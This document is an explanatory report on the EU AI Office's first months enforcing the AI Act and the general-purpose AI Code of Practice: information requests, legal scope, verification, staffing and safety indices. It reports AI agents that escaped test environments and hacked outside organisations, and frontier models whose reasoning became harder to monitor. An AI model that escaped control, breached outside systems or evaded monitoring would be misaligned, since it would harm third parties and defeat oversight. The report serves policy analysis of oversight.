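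The first months of enforcement partly support this reply. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said that some providers had not received the first safety requests because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions. The Commission also questioned companies that had signed, asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information after safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

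The reply is less convincing for transparency and copyright. Signatories normally give the Office their model documentation only when it asks, so the Office may know little more about them than about non-signatories. It knows what signatories have promised and which form they should have completed, but this hardly justifies sending many more requests to a non-signatory with equally good records.

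The Code is legally voluntary, but refusing to sign it brings burdens. A company the size of Meta can probably handle them. A start-up with two lawyers may feel that it has no real choice, although it is also less likely to have a model with systemic risk and so probably has to explain its compliance with fewer duties.

### What would show unequal treatment

A count of requests alone would not show why the AI Office treated two providers differently. Suppose it sends nine requests to a non-signatory in 2027 and two to a signatory with a similar model. If the non-signatory left half the questions unanswered, that would easily explain the difference. But if both companies had sent the same documents at the same time and neither had had a serious incident, the Office would need another reason for the extra requests.

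The Commission's reasons for a decision would be even more revealing. In the Canadian example, Article 55 requires the company to track incidents involving chatbot users, so the Commission could legitimately object that the company has no way to learn about them. But if the Commission rejected the 90-day deadline only because the Code sets 60 days, it would be enforcing the Code against a company that had not signed it. It would be just as unfair to accept a weak safeguard from a signatory and reject the same safeguard from a non-signatory.

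Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets fines, so a lower fine for a signatory would be suspicious only if the signatory had not kept the relevant commitments.

Outsiders cannot make most of these comparisons at present. Virkkunen did not say which companies had received the first requests, and providers' answers are usually confidential. Without naming companies, the Commission could publish how many requests it sends to signatories and non-signatories, and which duties they concern. But so few companies offer the most advanced models that readers could learn little about systemic risk from the totals. A court with access to the files of two similar providers could judge much better whether the Commission had treated them equally.

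## What has the AI Office done with its powers since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office requested information from providers but did not announce any model evaluations, requests for measures or fines. It sent the first information requests on 24 August 2026. In the autumn it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, and the Commission may soon open formal proceedings against both companies.

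### The first requests

Two days before the powers took effect, Borak (2026) reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* that the Office would probably begin with problems common to all providers, such as safety and security.

The letters of 24 August were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Euractiv, which interviewed Commissioner Henna Virkkunen that week, distinguishes between safety requests and copyright requests.

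The safety and security requests went to some developers of the most advanced models, which Virkkunen did not name. The Commission wanted to know:

- how they secure their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

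Virkkunen said the Commission did not write to every provider because it had been talking very closely with some of them in the preceding months.

The copyright requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with the EU's copyright rules. The Commission chose developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions on copyright. Euractiv had previously found that many developers published only sketchy summaries or none.

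The 30 companies may not have been a separate group. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) cites a Commission spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests on safety, security and training, which sounds like the total. Mätzler's description would explain the difference if every recipient got the same basic questions and some got extra ones. In any case, it would be wrong to conclude that the Commission asked 30 companies how they prevent model theft.

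The companies received the requests in late August, although some reports also give the impression that they date from September. The Commission said publicly a week later, on 1 September, that it had written to dozens of companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

The title of the letters is a little puzzling, because companies don't have to answer "simple" requests under EU competition law, but the AI Act requires providers to answer. Euractiv writes that the Commission can send a second request if it gets no answer, and that the company risks a fine after that. The Act does not require a second request before a fine. The Office may intend to send one anyway, but a provider would be unwise to count on it.

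### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

Shortly before 2 August, officials told reporters that both companies had informed the Commission before they went public, according to a report on Euronext's website. The companies were going to send more information, and one official left open whether the Commission would "follow up more formally".

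On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has not taken any formal step towards a recall.

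The Commission then demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, as the Swiss news site Inside IT reported on 12 October in *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). Two days later, Euronews's *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating the agents' attacks. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), said the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

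Virkkunen confirmed at a summit in Dublin that the Office had sent requests, but the quoted parts of her speech do not mention either company. She described the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", which matches the August requests, so her words alone could refer to those. The Commission has since confirmed that it sent requests to both companies, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the requests about the breaches to October.

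In November the news outlet Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for additional information. According to Uuk's summary of that report, the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response;
- what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

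These may be follow-up questions, as the word "additional" suggests, or a fuller account of the October requests. Stanciuc writes that those requests already included a question about whether the breaches had hit EU-based organisations.

The question about monitoring matters beyond the summer's incidents, because a company that can no longer tell what its model is doing during a test may not notice the next escape. Its answer to the question about the number of incidents would also be less reliable.

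On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies" from both. Opening proceedings would not mean that the Commission had found a breach.

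### Is the Commission moving too slowly?

Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that, by early October, critics within the EU were complaining about the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, three organisations that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they called for the EU to follow up the requests with its full range of powers, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market.

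Four months is not long for a case of this kind. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings, against X, about four months after the rules began to apply to the largest platforms, and it fined X two years later.

The critics have a better argument about evaluations, because the Office can evaluate a model for systemic risk without first requesting information, so it could have started testing in August. But a test would mainly show what the model can do. The Office needs documents and answers to find out why a company's test environment failed and what its managers knew.

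More incidents would make the delay look worse, and Virkkunen has said that incidents like the Hugging Face hack are likely to recur. She discussed such incidents with the scientific panel in early October. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews story, the experts told her that leading developers were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate cybersecurity and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. The panel does not appear to have sent a qualified alert.

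### Does the Act cover incidents during testing?

Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, so it is unclear whether the Commission can act against the companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute the Act's reach.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He considers it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped from a test. He said the law was not written with such escapes in mind.

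A Commission official, who spoke to Euronews anonymously, partly agreed. The official said that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good reason to want such a power, but it does not fit the Act's wording very well. Under Article 2, the exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market or put it into service, not on whether the model has affected the market. An escaped agent is not on offer to anyone, so its escape does not place it on the market.

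Article 2 also says that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face's live systems does not meet that definition, because it resulted from an unplanned escape.

The Commission has a stronger argument under Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its marketing and use. The Commission counts loss of control among those risks. According to a recital, providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research,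 according to Stanciuc.

This argument does not require the Commission to claim that an escape puts a model on the market, but it works only if the company does market the model in the EU at some point. Suppose a company tests two models in July, and both escape and break into a platform with European customers. The company releases model A in the EU in September and abandons model B. Whether the Act covers the escapes depends on the reading:

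| Reading of the Act | Model A, released in September | Model B, abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| All testing before release is exempt | Not covered | Not covered |
| The exemption ends when an escaped model affects the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| The duties cover the development of models that later reach the market | Covered | Not covered |

On the last reading, a company could avoid responsibility under the Act by abandoning the model, even if the escape did a lot of damage. That is unsatisfactory, but the Act mainly regulates what companies offer on the EU market. Victims could still sue, and the police could investigate the hack.

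The exemption covers only activities before a model reaches the market, so it would not apply if a company was testing a model that it already sold in the EU. Cornelißen notes that in September the Commission declined to comment on which versions were available in the EU.

OpenAI and Anthropic have another possible defence, because the incidents happened before 2 August 2026. Their duties already applied, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. It had also promised not to reproach signatories that were still implementing the Code before that date. A fine based only on events in July would therefore be vulnerable in court. The Commission would have a stronger case if it examined what the companies did from August onwards, for example whether they revised their risk assessments. It has asked about changed safety practices, which would help with this, though it may only want to know whether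 the same thing could happen again.

Despite the dispute, the Commission can request any information it needs to assess compliance, which would include whether a model was already on the market when it escaped. A company that refused to answer because it believed the Act did not apply would risk a fine if it was wrong. Both companies have replied, but this does not mean they accept the Commission's view of the law.

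The same is true of OpenAI's incident report. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach. Hennis (2026) argues in a training company's blog post, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, that the Act may not have required OpenAI to do so.

He could be right even if the Act covers testing. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious harm to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A breach of a software platform may cause none of these. California officials said the same breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI may have reported it in the EU only as a precaution.

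### Did signing the Code make a difference?

Signing the Code does not protect a provider from requests for information, and the Commission never promised that it would. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the whole Code, and both received formal questions about the incidents.

The Commission has not named the recipients of the August requests, so it is unclear whether they included signatories. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral AI whether the Commission had contacted them, and none replied immediately.

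At least two of the companies the Commission wrote to were not signatories, because it wrote to at least 31 and its list of signatories has never been known to include more than 29 names, counting xAI. If the list had already shrunk to its present 22 names by then, at least nine were not.

Some signatories probably received the safety questions as well, because most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code. This inference could be wrong, because the Commission could have sent the questions mainly to companies that have not signed, such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

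The legal basis for the requests was the Act. Under Article 91, the Commission must state the legal basis for each request, and a voluntary code cannot provide one. Mätzler describes the extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk as questions about Article 55, not about the Code's safety chapter. Many of the copyright requests concerned missing training summaries, which the Code does not cover, so a company that had followed every chapter of the Code but published no summary could have received a request.

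The Code may still have influenced the questions. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators or monitoring after release, although a recital touches on both. The Code's safety chapter covers them in much more detail. Officials may have used the chapter as a checklist, or they may have asked what any competent supervisor would ask. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the Commission has not published the letters.

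The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap with what signatories should report without being asked, in their incident reports and updated Model Reports. The Commission may have asked because the companies' reports lacked detail, or because the companies did not consider the Code applicable to models they were still testing. Nobody has publicly established that either company broke a commitment.

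If Virkkunen's explanation is accurate, dialogue with the Commission spared some providers in August. That dialogue does not show that they adhered to the Code, because she did not say that these providers had signed it, and non-signatories can also talk to the Commission.

OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the providers that Virkkunen spared in August, but by October they too had formal questions to answer, despite their dialogue with the Commission. In May 2026, Regnier had said that OpenAI was proactively offering access and that the Commission was having "good exchanges" with Anthropic, according to the American radio station KFGO. Agence Europe reported that Anthropic also offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before these became public.

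## Can the AI Office verify what providers tell it?

The AI Office can verify only part of what providers tell it. It can judge a copyright policy largely by reading it. But it has to test a model to find out what the model can do, and look inside a company to find out how well the model's weights are protected. It has legal powers for much of this, but its AI safety team has only about 40 people.

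Verification affects how much adherence to the Code is worth, because signatories write most of the evidence themselves. *Position* (2026), which proposes technical protocols for AI governance, describes how such evidence can mislead. A company can report only favourable results, leave out awkward information or test its model on unrepresentative examples. The last can happen in good faith, because a company that tests its safeguards only in English may believe that they work.

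Relying on companies' own assessments, as the EU does, is common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found self-assessment in 90 of the 136 provisions it compared, while 30 allowed for assessment by an independent third party. Independent checks usually took place at certification, not while a company was still developing its model.

### Reading a copyright policy

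The Office can ask a signatory for its copyright policy and compare it with the copyright chapter point by point. This takes little technical expertise, and a missing commitment is easy to spot.

Checking whether the company's web crawlers follow the policy is harder, but outsiders have some of the evidence. A newspaper's server records every visit, so the newspaper can see whether a crawler collected pages that were closed to crawlers, and it can send those records to the Office. The records would not help if the company had disguised its crawler or bought the articles from a data broker.

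Signatories of the transparency chapter must keep every earlier version of their model documentation for ten years, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). The Office can therefore compare what a company wrote before an incident with what it wrote afterwards, provided nobody has altered the older version. To guard against such changes, *Position* suggests that the company or an accredited third party digitally sign the test results together with a cryptographic hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. This would make later changes easy to prove, but a company could still record a false result in the first place.

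### Testing what a model can do

A Model Report must include at least five random samples per evaluation, but five can easily miss a problem. If a technical fault spoiled 10% of the test runs, five random samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including a spoiled run. With 50 samples, the chance would be over 99%. The Office can ask for more samples, but it has to trust the company to pick them at random unless it gets the complete records.

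Even complete records leave room for interpretation. Martino Lena points out that in the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's report on the model's tests, the company counted refusals as successes when measuring dangerous capabilities. It assumed that the model could have done any task it refused.

If a model completes 40 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, it scores 70% under OpenAI's rule. A company that counts refusals as failures would report 40% for the same model. OpenAI's rule is more cautious, but the Office cannot compare two companies' scores without knowing which rule each used. To learn what the model would have done in the 30 tasks it refused, someone has to test a version that does not refuse.

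The Code provides for this kind of access, though mainly for evaluators the company itself brings in. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must give independent evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. A signatory does not need external evaluators if it has shown that the model is about as safe as another model, or if it could not find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

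Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists methods such as fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computing time. The Office can read which methods a company used, but it may have to repeat the evaluation to find out whether the company tried hard enough.

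The AI Office can demand access to a model to check what its provider says, which is an advantage over bodies that test models by agreement with their developers. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. A provider that refused the AI Office access to a model on the EU market would risk a fine.

Some claims may be impossible to check even with good access. A paper on behavioural testing, also titled *Position* (2026), argues that company documents and tests of a model's behaviour cannot show that the model has no hidden objectives. A model that behaves well in every test might still behave differently elsewhere. According to the paper, outsiders can verify narrower claims, such as robustness against specified inputs, by rerunning the same tests.

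This is already a practical problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released the model anyway and treated its underlying alignment (roughly, how well its goals match the ones its developers intended) as the main safeguard. The Office could check that OpenAI ran the tests it described, but would struggle to verify its claim about the model's alignment.

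### Inspecting protection against theft

Weight security is the hardest of these subjects to judge from documents alone. A company can send the Office its security policy, a diagram of its network and a list of the 50 employees who are allowed to copy the weights. If 12 former contractors still had working accounts, none of these documents would show it. An inspector could find out only by examining the live system, trying to break into it or talking to the engineers who run it.

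*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview a provider's staff during investigations, as well as to demand access to its infrastructure. But Articles 91 and 92 do not mention unannounced inspections, which the Commission can carry out in competition cases. A provider would therefore normally have time to close those 12 accounts before anyone looked. That would at least improve its security, but the Office might never learn how long the accounts had been open.

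*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study of how well AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments. The study found that they did worst on securing model weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors have access to a programming interface for a few weeks. Higher levels add internal documents, interviews with staff and eventually continuous verification. A signatory's own test results would not reach even the lowest level. Signatories must normally use external evaluators, whose reports could reach it if the evaluators had enough access.

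Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators. People embedded in a company would notice much more than officials who read reports in Brussels, but they might also become reluctant to criticise the people they work with.

### The staff and experts available

Two news reports from late July 2026 gave similar staff figures. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, wrote that the Office's "evaluation unit" had 36 staff. Two days later, Soares reported a Commission official's figure of 38 for the AI safety team. Both figures very probably describe the same team, counted on slightly different dates or by slightly different methods.

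The number 38 also refers to the additional posts that the Commission has proposed for the Office, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. McNeil described them as a new team that the EU was already adding to the Office, which seems premature.

| Figure | Whom it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | The whole AI Office, in six teams | Commission official, in Soares, 30 July |
| 38 | The AI safety team | The same official |
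| 34 | The regulation and compliance team | The same official |
| 36 | The "evaluation unit", probably the AI safety team | Stan, 28 July |
| About 35 | People who work on enforcement, probably the regulation and compliance team | Chloé Touzet of the research organisation SaferAI, in Soares |
| About 40 | The AI safety unit | The New York Times, in Uuk, 27 September |
| 38 more | Proposed posts that do not exist yet | Commission, in Soares |

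If 5 to 15 providers have the extra duties for systemic risk, as the Code's drafters assumed, the AI safety team's 38 people amount to roughly three to eight per provider. That may be enough to read the documents carefully, but it is very few people to repeat a company's evaluations, especially when the company releases a new model every few months. The team also has other work.

The 60 members of the scientific panel can help the Office check what providers tell it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The Commission can appoint panel members or outside experts as evaluators, but it is unclear how quickly it could assemble a team. Mätzler reports that the Office has also appointed a Lead Scientific Adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The adviser can help the Office choose better tests but cannot run many of them alone.

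If the 2027 budget includes all 38 new posts, the Office will grow by about a quarter, to 183 people. They might not all work on models, since the Office now also supervises many AI systems.

### What independent researchers have found

Researchers outside the Office cannot directly measure adherence to the Code, because they do not see most of what signatories submit. They can compare companies' public documents with the Code or with criteria the researchers choose themselves.

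The closest comparison with the safety and security chapter is the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). It sets Measure 4.1, which requires measurable levels of acceptable risk, beside the published frameworks of five companies, all dated between April and September 2025:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described their thresholds mostly in words, such as whether a model could significantly help someone cause severe harm. Anthropic wrote that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold".
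- Meta, which has not signed the Code, used three levels, from releasing a model to stopping its development, and also defined them in words.
- xAI set numbers. Its model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The Institute found no published safety framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

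xAI's thresholds are the easiest to check, but this does not make them the safest. The Institute noted that xAI had not tied them to particular threats or safeguards, and a model that lies 45% of the time would pass. An official who checked only whether a threshold was measurable would prefer xAI's framework to Anthropic's.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the Code. The median score was 18%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and Anthropic highest, at 34%; both have signed the whole Code. A company that combined the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with known methods.

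The study also explains that a supervisor would find these frameworks hard to use because companies wrote that they "may consider" a step or would act "as appropriate", which makes it difficult to show later that they broke a promise. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with good practices but a vague document would score badly. Signatories may also have given the Office more detail than they published.

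The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+, and Mistral AI came last with an F.

The five companies that have signed the safety and security chapter averaged 1.59 on the index, where the best grade is 4.3. The four that have not signed averaged 0.89. This is weak evidence that signing improves safety, because companies that already cared about safety may have been more willing to sign, and signing the Code is itself one of the 37 indicators. Individual results also vary widely. Meta, which has not signed, came fourth, ahead of the signatories xAI and Mistral AI.

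The Institute told Mistral AI to publish a full safety framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) does not include Mistral AI among the twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. This does not prove that Mistral AI has broken the Code, because signatories send their full Framework to the Office and the public may see only a summary.

The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a dangerous limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. A signatory may weaken its Framework and then follow the new version perfectly, so the Office has to judge each change as well as whether the company follows the current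 text.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models from 13 providers on 21 questions. It drew the questions from the Code's transparency chapter and documentation form, and answered them using providers' websites, model cards and technical papers (*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, 2026). The average score was 26.9 out of 42. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the AI Act in mind, scored highest with 38, and two of Meta's models shared third place with 31. The Code does not require signatories to publish this documentation, so a low score means that customers can learn little without asking the provider, which may still have the documents.

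Providers must make the training summary public, so it is a fairer test of compliance. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries and had found only five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many of those companies had released updated models. They also developed 242 measures of a summary's quality, including its completeness and clarity. The Office could use these measures, but it would still need a provider's internal records to find out whether the listed sources are the ones the company used.

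None of this shows what the Code has achieved since enforcement began. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) compared signatories with other developers, but suggests that the policy had made minimal impact so far because the Code was new and nobody could yet impose fines.

### The open letter and other criticism

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain focused on this problem in an open letter published in November 2026. According to Uuk, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' "self-declarations" and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, for example by checking evaluation results and the amount of computation a company uses.

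Simple arithmetic can expose an implausible figure for the computation used in training. If a company trains a model for 60 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, the chips could perform about 10^26 operations at full speed. If the company reported 9 × 10^24, just below the threshold for systemic risk, its chips would have run at less than 9% of their capacity. Large training runs usually reach several times that percentage, so the Office would have good reason to ask for the logs. It would still depend on the company for the number of chips, because Article 91 does not let it demand records from a cloud provider.

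Other critics have complained about the Office's speed and resources. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. The New York Times reported that a lack of staff and money had hampered enforcement. Uuk summarised Voss's comments and the newspaper's report in October.

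*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. Officials say that OpenAI had told the Commission beforehand. Both accounts could be true if the Commission did not tell Parliament. Either way, the information came from OpenAI, not from the Office's own monitoring.

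In early October, Uuk also reported that Commissioner Virkkunen had told a conference that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and had called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. She was speaking mainly about American resistance to international AI rules, not the Office's resources. Such cooperation could help if those organisations shared their tests and experts, since the Office would not have to develop everything itself. The Commission has also asked for the 38 extra posts, but more staff will help with verification only if some of them test models and inspect security instead of reading more reports.

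Touzet, whose organisation is among the critics, suggested that the AI Office could manage with its present staff by concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems sensible, although it would leave smaller providers' documentation largely unchecked.

### What OpenAI says about its own compliance

On 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. According to 高, OpenAI says its approach relies on tests before release, system cards, a network of outside testers who try to make its models misbehave, and its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave.

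These practices are relevant, and some go further than the Code requires, since anyone can read a system card while a Model Report can stay confidential. Without the card, outsiders would not know how OpenAI counted refusals or that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

OpenAI wrote the system cards and the Model Spec, and it decides what its outside testers may examine. These documents show that OpenAI has procedures on the subjects the Code covers. To establish that OpenAI adheres to the Code, the Office would have to check some of the claims, such as a score on a hacking test or a limit on who can copy the weights, against the model and the company's systems.
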